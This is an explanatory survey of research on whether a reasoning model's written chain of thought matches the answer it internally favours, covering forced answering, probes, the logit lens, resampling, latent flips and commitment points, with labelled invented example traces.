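# When a Language Model's Written Reasoning and Its Internal Answer Disagree

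## What a latent answer is and how it can differ from the text

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The model writes everything this way, including any reasoning before an answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a single draw can change the text that follows. For example, a model may continue "The current year is" with 2021 or 2024, and the year it writes can change whom it then names as the British head of state.

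The network consists of layers, often several dozen. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, an operation called the unembedding turns the list at the newest token into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are converted into probabilities, from which the next token is drawn. A person using the model sees the tokens but not the activations, which can be recorded by someone with access to the model.

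Reasoning models write at length before they answer. This text is called the written trace, or chain of thought, and a marker usually separates it from the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek-AI, describes the training of one such model. An early version, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning. It attempted each problem many times, and training made the rewarded responses more likely. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent at one stage of training.

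DeepSeek trained the finished R1 in further stages, adding examples with a conversational style of thinking, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards from models of human preference. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary. The safety reward also covered the reasoning, but only to detect harmful content. None of these stages compared the trace with the answer the model would have given halfway through. Training of this kind favors traces that end in right answers, and it does not directly reward the model for stating that its answer has changed. The traces could still be accurate, since an accurate running account might well help a model reach the right answer, but the training does not guarantee accuracy.

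### The latent answer and four ways to read it

Suppose someone stops a trace after its fifth sentence. The model has not answered yet, but its probabilities may already lean one way. The answer they favor at that point is the latent answer. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, make this exact with a distribution:

pₖ(a) = the probability that the final answer is a, given the question and the first k tokens of the trace

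The probability pₖ(a) that the model will reach answer a from point k takes into account every possible continuation, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. The latent answer at point k is the answer with the highest pₖ(a), and the latent answers at successive points form the answer trajectory. In the paper's example, a model first favors 12 and later 18, which the final answer alone would not show.

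Nobody can add up all the possible continuations, so researchers estimate the latent answer with a readout. Four readouts are in common use, and they measure slightly different things.

Forced answering cuts the trace at a chosen point and makes the model answer at once. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this after every sentence by adding the marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening words of an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, get a probability for each letter by rescaling the model's scores for A to D to add up to one. The method's weakness is that the model would not have stopped there on its own, which is why Boppana and colleagues call the forcing prompt "off-policy". The prompt's format can also change the result, and the crudest format can produce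 no result at all. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a test that looked for an option letter in the very next token and failed on all 425 rows of data for one reasoning model, because that model opens every reply with a block of reasoning.

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it early answering and used it to test whether a model had reached its answer before it finished reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight tasks, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

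Subtler errors in forced answers are harder to spot. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) capped seven reasoning models at 1,500 tokens on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The models' forced answers were 71.7% accurate. Jev, a separate model that picks an option without writing anything, reached 75.8% from roughly the last thousand tokens of the same traces. Jev scores 68.0% with no trace, so part of its lead probably comes from its own knowledge rather than from anything forcing failed to draw out. The lead also shrank from 4.1 points to 2.9 when Wang and colleagues kept only the five models that used the stricter of two forcing formats. Format may account for some of the gap, although the two models they dropped may differ in other ways. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model forced to answer before any reasoning gave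 its usual answer on 67% of test questions. On the other third, either the reasoning changed the answer or the forced answer failed to match the model's latent answer, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute how likely the model is to continue with fixed phrases for "yes" and for "no", without using a forcing prompt. They then take the difference between the two log-probabilities. The calculation is exact, but the result depends on the phrases they choose.

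A probe is a small classifier that works on activations. Researchers record activations from many traces, label each trace with the final answer it reached, fit the classifier, and test it on traces it has not seen. The probe then gives a probability for each option at any token, using very little compute. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance, while probes that pooled activations across the whole trace so far worked well, so a failed probe does not prove that the activations contain no answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a successful probe may have detected something else, such as the option name that the model is about to write.

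The logit lens needs no classifier. It applies the model's unembedding, normally used only after the last layer, to the activations of an intermediate layer and shows which words rank highest there. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens at the end of each reasoning step to measure the probability of the correct answer's token, and counts the model as committed when that probability is above 0.3. A low probability can therefore mean that the model has settled on no answer or on a wrong one. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method for non-experts, cautions that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

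In resampling, researchers return to one point in the trace, have the model generate many continuations from there, and count the final answers. If 95 of 100 continuations end in C, the reading for C is 95%. Bigelow and colleagues did this token by token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did it sentence by sentence with 100 continuations each, which would mean more than 14,000 continuations for a trace of their average length, 144 sentences. Even with 100 continuations, the count is noisy, with a standard error of five percentage points when the true share is one half. The continuations also have to be sampled randomly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that always takes its most probable token will repeat the rest of the original trace, so an unchanging answer would not be informative.

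Resampling also measures something different from forced answering. Forced answering estimates the answer the model could give now, while resampling estimates the answer it will probably reach, which is what the distribution pₖ(a) describes. For example, a trace may depend on a calculation that the model has not written yet but nearly always gets right. Forced answers will then be poor until the calculation appears, as Bogdan and colleagues note, but resampling will already show the probable final answer.

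### Hidden from the reader, not independent of the text

In a language model of the usual design with fixed weights, the latent answer is determined by the text so far. After five sentences of reasoning, for example, it depends on the question and those five sentences. This is because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations at a given token depend only on the text up to and including it, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) explain in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. The same text gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Models do store activations from earlier tokens to save time, but these are not a private record, because anyone with the weights could recompute them from the text. The latent answer is still hidden in the sense that a reader may find no statement of it in the text.

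If a readout favors B at the end of sentence four and C at the end of sentence five, the tokens of sentence five caused the change, unless the readout uses sampling and the change is due to chance. A reader may not see anything in the sentence's meaning that explains the change.

The dependence is also close in the other direction. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for standard models, different texts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. Słowikowski and Majewski later reconstructed ten-token passages from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small older model, and got 97.5% of them exactly right with their most thorough settings. A probe therefore works on activations that still contain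 the text, so if the trace has already stated "the answer is C", the probe may only be picking that up.

### Two invented traces

This example and its numbers are invented. A shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises the reduced price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original? The options are (A) 4% higher, (B) unchanged, (C) 4% lower, and (D) 20% lower. The percentages come from forced answering after each step.

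| Step | Smooth trace | B | C | Doubting trace | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a starting price of 100. | 74% | 18% | 0.8 times 1.2 is 0.96. | 93% |
| 2 | The cut removes 20. | 75% | 17% | So the price ends 4% lower. | 95% |
| 3 | That leaves 80. | 72% | 20% | Wait, don't the changes cancel? | 92% |
| 4 | Next comes the rise of 20%. | 66% | 26% | No, the rise starts from a lower price. | 96% |
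| 5 | It applies to the 80. | 20% | 72% | Wait, let me try a price of 50. | 94% |
| 6 | 20% of 80 is 16. | 10% | 86% | 50 falls to 40, which rises to 48. | 97% |
| 7 | The price is now 96. | 3% | 96% | Wait, is that 2% or 4%? | 93% |
| 8 | That is 4% below the start. | 1% | 98% | A loss of 2 from 50 is 4%. | 98% |

Every sentence of the smooth trace is true, and none mentions a change of answer. Yet the forced answer is B through step 4 and C from step 5 on. This is a latent flip, and it is sustained because C remains the top answer to the end. If B had returned at step 6, the flip would have been transient. Datta and colleagues treat detours of up to three steps as noise.

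The commitment point is the first point after which the latent answer no longer changes. In the smooth trace, this is step 5 if only the top answer is considered. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also require the favored answer to stay at or above a threshold from then on, which moves the commitment point to step 6 with a threshold of 80% and to step 7 with 90%. A commitment point therefore means little unless the readout and threshold are reported with it.

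A record of confidence alone would not have shown the flip. At steps 3 and 5 the top answer has 72% and the runner-up 20%, but B and C have switched places. If A and D have 4% each at both steps, the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is the same. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues prove that, in general, a series of entropies does not determine which answers were most probable.

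In the doubting trace, C never falls below 92%. The trace uses "wait" three times without changing its answer, although "wait" is a backtracking phrase, meaning one that expresses doubt, checking or a change of course. The commitment point is step 1 even with the 90% threshold, so the other seven steps are post-commitment text. The checks may still have been able to overturn C, because a check that could have done so but happened to confirm C would produce the same numbers as one that could not.

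Text can be steady or wavering, and so can the latent answer, which gives four combinations:

| | Latent answer steady | Latent answer changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Text steady** | One argument, with one answer in front throughout | One argument, while the favored answer changes (the smooth trace) |
| **Text wavering** | Doubts and checks, while one answer stays in front (the doubting trace) | Doubts and checks, and the favored answer changes too |

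A reader with only the text can tell the rows apart but not the columns, which is one reason people confuse the two kinds of consistency. A trace's column can also depend on the readout. Suppose a researcher returned to step 2 of the smooth trace and let the model continue 100 times, and it got the arithmetic right in 97 of them. Resampling would put C at 97% at the same step where forced answering put B at 75%. If later steps gave similar counts, the smooth trace would fall in different columns under the two readouts.

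## Forcing an answer after every sentence: how often the latent answer changes

Datta and colleagues used forced answering to count how often the latent answer changes in real traces. They tested four models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the latter at two levels of reasoning effort. They forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence, so a trace of n sentences gave n + 1 answers, A₀ to Aₙ.

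The researchers used four kinds of task. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, they recorded the most probable letter. For 500 mathematics problems whose correct answers were single-token numbers, they recorded the most probable token. In 1,000 search problems, the model had to write a query for a search tool. Two queries counted as the same answer if a separate small model placed them close in meaning (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). In 1,000 tool-selection problems, the model had to choose one tool from a list.

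### Switches, transient flips and smoothing

Datta and colleagues call a latent flip from one cut to the next a switch:

switches = the number of positions i from 0 to n − 1 where Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

t* = the largest i where Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁, or −1 if there is none

The last switch happens between t* and t* + 1. The text after it is everything the model writes after sentence t* + 1.

A transient flip starts at position i if, for some ℓ from 1 to k, the next ℓ answers all differ from Aᵢ and the one after them, Aᵢ₊ℓ₊₁, equals Aᵢ. The paper uses k = 3, so a change that lasts four sentences before reverting does not count as transient.

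To remove the detours they used a rule called hold-for-k smoothing. It accepts a new answer only after that answer has appeared k times in a row:

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ if the last k answers up to and including Aᵢ are all the same; otherwise Ãᵢ = Ãᵢ₋₁

Here is an invented trajectory with its smoothed version for k = 2:

| After sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
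| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | – | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

The forced answers switch three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. The only transient flip starts at position 1, where B lasts for one sentence before C returns. The last switch, to D, has t* = 4 and is not a transient flip because C never returns.

B never appears twice in a row, so smoothing removes it. D first appears after sentence 5, but the smoothed answer changes only after sentence 6, when D has appeared twice. One switch remains, and it comes one step late. In general the delay is k − 1 steps, because the rule uses only past answers. Someone could therefore apply it while the model is still writing.

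Smoothing can move the last switch later or earlier. In this trajectory it moves the switch later, leaving two sentences after it instead of three. If the model had briefly switched to B and back near the end of the trace, smoothing would have moved the last switch much earlier.

### How many answers changed

These are the averages for Qwen3-4B, the model behind the paper's main figures. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is after smoothing.

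| Task | Traces with any switch | Switches per trace | Transient flips per trace | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41%, 33% | 3.59, 0.61 | 2.02 | 555, 867 |
| Numeric answer | 81%, 77% | 7.15, 1.64 | 3.40 | 847, 1,193 |
| Search query | 47%, 37% | 0.85, 0.41 | 0.26 | 148, 107 |
| Tool selection | 2%, 1% | 0.21, 0.02 | 0.14 | 647, 856 |

Datta and colleagues report that the answer changes in only 32% of queries. That fits the smoothed counts, which give 31% when each task is weighted by its size; the unsmoothed counts give 37%. The figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Tool selection almost never produces a switch, and without it the smoothed share would be 43%. On numeric problems alone, the answer usually changes.

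The paper gives about three transient flips per trace for multiple-choice and numeric tasks, but the averages across the six model settings differ by task, at roughly 1.6 for multiple choice and 4.6 for numeric answers. The flips are concentrated in some of the traces. Multiple-choice traces from Qwen3-4B that flip at all do so almost nine times on average, and smoothing reduces that to about two.

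The other main figure, the 760 or so tokens that Qwen3-4B writes after its final switch, is also close to the smoothed results, whose plain average over the four tasks is 756 (the raw average is 549). It seems to leave out traces with no switch. Such a trace would count entirely as post-switch text, and 98% of tool-selection traces have no switch, yet the reported share of text after the last switch on that task is only 41%. So the 760 tokens apply to the traces that changed their answer. In the others, the model already favored its final answer before the trace began, at least according to this readout.

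A stable answer can still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also tested harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Accuracy there was 5.2%, but in 39% of the traces the answer never changed, even before smoothing. At least a third of the traces must therefore have kept the same wrong answer from start to finish.

### What stopping early costs

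If the text after the last switch changes nothing, a model could stop there and save the tokens. But nobody can be sure a switch was the last one until the trace has ended. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, from the activations at the end of a sentence, whether the last switch had passed, and stopped the trace when the probe's score crossed a threshold.

For Qwen3-4B on multiple choice, using the probe to decide when to stop saved 483 tokens per question, or 38% of the trace, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Saving 1,009 tokens lowered it by 8.8 points. Skipping the reasoning altogether lowered it by 14.6 points, a fairly small loss that is consistent with the large share of answers that never changed. Stopping at random points was clearly worse than using the probe, saving 513 tokens but lowering accuracy by 4.5 points.

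Numeric problems depend much more on the reasoning, and skipping it lowered accuracy by 60 points. A probe trained on all four tasks saved 502 tokens with a loss of 1.3 points, but the loss rose to 7.7 points at 861 tokens saved and 19.2 points at 1,048. The paper's main text gives a loss of roughly 4% for 1,000 tokens saved, which does not match these figures from its appendix. Every loss is a multiple of 1/78, so the numeric test set probably had only 78 problems, each worth 1.3 points.

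Forecasting is at the other extreme. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning improved accuracy over forced answers by only 1.9 points on questions like those in the training data.

### Are transient flips changes of preference or noise?

Datta and colleagues discount brief flips as "unlikely to correspond to changes in the model's final decision", because they do not last long enough to affect the output. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the last switch, but it leaves open which answer the model favored during the flip.

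Sampling noise can't explain flips in multiple-choice and numeric answers, because the researchers took the most probable option at each cut instead of sampling one. It may explain some flips in the search task, where the model sampled its queries. Near-ties are a more serious concern. If B has 41% and C has 40%, a shift of one or two points reverses them, and this is counted the same as a move from 95% to 5%.

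The forcing prompt can also produce switches. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut Qwen3-32B's traces on 500 mathematics problems after the first tenth. On 208 of the problems, the forced answer was wrong, although at least six of eight free continuations from the same point ended in the right answer. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The forced answer was 50 and stayed 50 through 80% of the trace. Another was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. The right answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of f. A count of switches would include the change from 4 to 256, although the model was only partway through a calculation.

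The comparison shows that early forced answers are often poor predictors of the answer a trace will reach. The gap between forcing and resampling shrank from 54 points at 10% of the trace to under 5 points at 70%. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can state it, but resampling also counts answers that the model has yet to work out. Continuations from the 10% point were right 82% of the time, which is also the model's accuracy when it starts from scratch.

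Evidence on whether the prompt's wording matters is mixed. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, forced a letter after every tenth of the trace and got similar overall results with two different endings to the reasoning. This supports the averages, though individual switches could still depend on the ending. They also found that Qwen3-8B put a mathematical answer box in 27% of its traces, which artificially pushed its forced answer toward "A" and lowered its accuracy at the end of the trace. Datta and colleagues probably avoided this problem, because their prompt supplied the opening of the answer up to the letter.

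A model may keep reasoning after its reasoning is closed. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker partway through traces and looked for a second marker, a sign that the model had kept reasoning in its answer. A second marker appeared in 1% to 3% of cases on average for Qwen3-14B, but in 23% to 34% for QwQ-32B. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by excluding forced answers that resume the calculation.

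Finally, a flip may reflect the sentence just before it. If that sentence reads "Suppose the answer is B", the forced answer may well be B, which would be neither random noise nor a real change of preference. The transient flips are probably a mixture of all these things, in proportions that can't be determined from the counts. Forcing each answer several times with differently worded prompts, and recording the margin between the top two options, would help to separate them.

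Datta and colleagues did not check whether the switches are mentioned in the text. They would count a switch the same way whether the sentence before it was "No, it must be D" or gave no hint of a change. Their results therefore show that latent answers change, but not that they change without any sign in the text.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases from the AIME competition in which the model R1-32B was right with a smaller token budget and wrong with a larger one. In 54 of them (67.5%), the text openly abandoned the correct answer. In one example, the model correctly counted 220 possibilities, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. Many harmful changes are therefore visible to a reader. However, the sample contains only changes from right to wrong and provides little evidence about brief flips.

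### One large rise in confidence

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also forced an answer after every sentence, but they measured the model's confidence in it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on four benchmarks: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

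For each sentence i they computed a confidence pᵢ from the probability of the forced answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the i with the largest Δᵢ

The rise in confidence at the boundary is usually sharp. The definition guarantees only that a boundary exists, because every trace has a largest rise. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest in the median trace (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9, from 3,119 traces). On MATH-500, the model's confidence was mostly close to either its starting or final level.

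Before the boundary, many traces had no confident answer. Others had one or more "mid-guesses", which are answers that differ from the final one but have a confidence above the midpoint between the trace's starting and ending confidence. Traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without, at about 688 tokens compared with 306. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint in every trace. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

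When GPT-OSS-20B attempted the same MATH-500 problem more than once, the sets of mid-guesses overlapped heavily, with a median Jaccard similarity (shared guesses divided by all distinct guesses) of 0.71. Random noise would not produce that much overlap, but partial results might, because a model that solves a problem the same way twice will pass through the same intermediate numbers.

Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the forced answer before any reasoning was wrong and the reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This removes every trace whose answer never changes, which was more than half of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces. Their result is compatible with that of Datta and colleagues, since many answers are stable from the start and those that improve with reasoning often do so in one step.

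First-token readings cannot distinguish answers that begin with the same token. In one Qwen3-14B trace, the final answer was 49, but 420, 406, 40 and 44 also begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such collisions, about 9% on average. Datta and colleagues recorded only one token for numeric answers, so a change from 420 to 4 would not have shown up as a switch.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces by up to five in either direction. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after it. When they altered half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

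The comparison is uneven because the runs with damage after the boundary still contained the undamaged first part, while the other runs contained nothing after the boundary. The 72% also means that heavy damage to the later text changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the later steps as having "little to no influence on final outputs". Those steps may have little effect when they are correct but still be able to change the answer when they are wrong.

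The wording did not reliably show where the boundary was. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check", and found similar shares before and after the boundary in all three models. A reader who took these words as evidence that the answer was still unsettled would often be wrong.

A probe was a better guide to the boundary than the wording. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the probe's first signal used 39% fewer tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row used 26% fewer tokens and kept 98%.

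*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) appears to point the other way. After the first reasoning step, the model in that study gave only 3.5% as many correct answers as after the full chain, and accuracy then rose gradually. But average accuracy can rise gradually even when each trace's answer changes suddenly, if the traces change at different steps. The low starting figure contrasts with Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice results, but less so with their numeric ones, where only 19% of Qwen3-4B's traces kept one answer throughout. Question difficulty also affects how early an answer settles.

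### Right answers that disappear, and reversals as a warning sign

Scalena and colleagues' selection also removed traces that start right and end wrong. *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the method of Ballon and colleagues to Gemma 4 12B to look for correct answers that the model later abandons. It uses 1,198 questions, 1,000 from the broad exam MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond. On 179 questions (14.9%), the forced answer was correct at some point in the trace but the final answer was wrong. The share was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on GPQA Diamond.

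Ballon and colleagues found lower rates in other models, 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro and 7% to 11% on GPQA Diamond. They compared only the answers before and after reasoning, so they would not have counted a correct answer that appeared and then disappeared in between.

The post suggests that some of these traces pass through a state of "fragile correctness", in which the model favors the right answer but further reasoning can move it away. Alternatively, a model that cannot solve a question may be guessing, moving between several options and landing on the right one by luck. When the author reran the questions from the beginning, 46.8% of the losses of a correct answer happened again, far more than in the comparison groups. In about a quarter of the reruns, the model lost a correct answer that had reached a probability above 0.9, which makes random guessing less likely in those cases. But the post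 acknowledges that hard questions would also produce repeated losses.

A commenter proposed keeping the text up to the correct answer and sampling many continuations from there. The author replied that a lucky guess would probably disappear in most continuations too, so the test would show how fragile the answer was at that point, but not why. In the post, stopping traces when a probe predicted that the correct answer would be lost raised accuracy on the affected questions by at most 5.2%.

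If answers move back and forth during real problem solving, the movement might help to distinguish it from reasoning written around an answer the model already had. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, tested this on 50 grade-school arithmetic problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They ran each problem once normally and once with the correct answer supplied as a hint. Every 30 tokens they cut the trace and sampled five forced answers, which gave a curve:

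c(t) = the share of forced answers after t tokens that match the model's own final answer

They had expected more backward movement in normal runs than in hinted runs, and measured it as the share of the trace in which the curve was falling. This measure did not separate the two conditions. Its AUROC was 0.520, so a randomly chosen normal run scored higher than a randomly chosen hinted run about 52% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

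The time of commitment, when at least four of the five forced answers first match the final answer, distinguished hinted runs from normal ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.878. The median was 73% of the way through the trace in normal runs and 3% in hinted runs. Some of this difference is due to the design, since the hint was still in the prompt when the researchers forced the answers.

The negative result comes from a weak test of backward movement. With five samples, the curve can take only six values, and the median run in both conditions showed no backward movement. The curve also tracks only the final answer, so it misses changes between two other answers. Still, for short arithmetic traces from a small model, checking for a reversal did not help determine whether the model had been given the answer.

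## Sampling many continuations: answers that turn on an unremarkable word

Forced answering interrupts the model, whereas resampling means letting it finish many times and counting how often it reaches each answer. Bigelow and colleagues developed a very fine-grained version in December 2024 and used it to look for forking tokens, single tokens that decide the outcome.

They started from one response, the base path, in which the model took its most probable token at every position. At each position they listed up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They placed each of these after the text so far, let the model write 30 continuations, and had a second model extract the final answers. This gave two kinds of distribution:

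oₜ,w = the distribution of final answers when token w stands at position t

oₜ = the average of the oₜ,w, weighted by the probability of each w

The second is an estimate of pₖ just before the token at position t is drawn.

To find abrupt shifts, they reduced each oₜ to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. They then fitted the series with straight lines that could break at some positions. They counted a trace as having a change point if the fit favored at least one break over none by more than nine to one.

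Reducing a distribution to one number, its distance from the starting distribution, can hide which answer is ahead. If a model starts evenly split among A, B and C, 80% for B is as far from the start as 80% for C, so the test could miss a switch between them. A change point can also mark a rise in the probability of an answer that was already ahead. Change points and latent flips are therefore different, although a large change point will often also be a latent flip.

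### How common the forks were, and what they looked like

Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They asked it to think step by step on every task except the story task. Analyzing one trace took about a million tokens.

| Task | What the model had to do | Traces with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |
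| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

The plain average is 29%, but some of these changes are unsurprising. In many LastLetter traces, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the answer, so a reader would see the change as it happened.

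Other forks came earlier. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common one until the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", after which nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara. The name is clearly important, but a reader couldn't tell from the sentence that another actress had been the most likely answer one token earlier. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but then gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

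The strangest case is a word problem about electricity, where the leading answer depended on what the model wrote after "weekly consumption". The answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis, which only introduced a side remark such as a unit, and $504 if it wrote "by". Both answers were wrong, though the correct one, 21, had led at the start. In their conference abstract, Bigelow and colleagues mention a fork between a space and a colon.

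*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, correctly found that the book cost 25.00. It then wrote that it would "calculate the loss", and the word "loss" sharply shifted the distribution of answers from the correct one, a 3% profit, to a 3% loss. A reader who had not subtracted 25.00 from 25.75 could easily overlook that word.

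*A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026) gives a chess example in which the model recommends one move after proposing to analyze "the position" and a different move after proposing to analyze "the step". Modenbach followed only the most probable continuation of each version, so the example doesn't show how much the choice of word changed the probability of each move.

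Bigelow and colleagues picked their examples by hand, and none of these studies measured which words looked decisive to people. The examples show that a model's answer can depend on an unremarkable word, but not how often this happens.

Bigelow and colleagues also examined the tokens that the model could have drawn but didn't. For each position, they added up the probability of all tokens that would have shifted the answer distribution by a large amount (about 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers). Averaged by task, the estimated chance of getting through the whole response without drawing such a token was only 13% to 33%. It was 20% for CoinFlip, which is surprising because that task had no change points. Across traces, this measure had almost no correlation with the number of change points.

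An estimate from 30 continuations is also noisy, with a standard error of about nine percentage points when the true share is one half. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 MMLU questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models, and with 1,000 continuations on two questions. Most of the small movements disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks. Forks that shifted the probability by at least 15 points appeared in 35 questions, and forks of at least 20 points appeared in 21. The large forks are therefore real, but small movements in a 30-sample curve are usually noise.

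### Why a jump needs an uncertain token

A simple identity governs this readout. Every continuation from point k begins with exactly one next token, so the continuations can be sorted by that token. A share q(w) of them begin with w, and of those a share pₖ₊₁(a | w) end in answer a. Adding up the groups gives:

pₖ(a) = the sum over all tokens w of q(w) × pₖ₊₁(a | w)

The current distribution is the average of the possible next distributions, weighted by the probability of each next token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.2 and leads to answer B 90% of the time, while each alternative leads to B 5% of the time. The current probability of B is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. The next token will either raise it by 68 percentage points or lower it by 17, and these changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

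The identity also limits the size of a jump. Let q be the probability of the token that the model draws, r the share of B after that token, and s the average share of B after all the others. Then:

pₖ(B) = q × r + (1 − q) × s

r − pₖ(B) = (1 − q) × (r − s)

Since r and s both lie between 0 and 1, the share of B can change by at most 1 − q. A token with a probability of 95% can change it by at most five percentage points, and a token with a probability of 100% can't change it at all, so a jump under resampling always occurs at a token where the model could have sampled a different one.

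Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point, and many of the most likely change points were high-probability tokens. The identity implies that a change at a nearly certain token must be small, slightly misplaced or due to noise. They report that their method initially found too many change points in traces where little was happening, so they adjusted its settings by hand to reduce the number.

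Forced answering has no such limit. In the shop example, forced answers flip from B to C, while resampling can show C as the most likely answer throughout. A flip under forced answering can therefore occur because the model has completed a predictable step in its calculation, which may also explain some of the transient flips that Datta and colleagues counted. A genuine jump under resampling means that a different ending would have become more likely if the model had sampled different text at that point.

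A jump requires an uncertain token, but not every uncertain token produces one. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long trace from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and samples 16 completions from each line break. Early on, while the model repeatedly made and corrected mistakes in an area calculation, the chance of a correct answer varied between 0.62 and 1.00. But six of the ten branch points chosen for high uncertainty about the next token came later in the trace, where the model was choosing between interchangeable wordings and all the completions were correct.

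Averaging only over successful traces gives a different result. If the trace in the example ends in B, there is an 82% chance (0.18 / 0.22) that the model drew the word that favors B. Among traces that end in B, B's average share of continuations therefore rises from 22% to about 75% at that token, even though the average change over all traces is zero. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, among traces that end correctly, the chance of a correct answer never falls on average from one token to the next. A steady climb in the average curve is therefore partly a result of selecting those traces.

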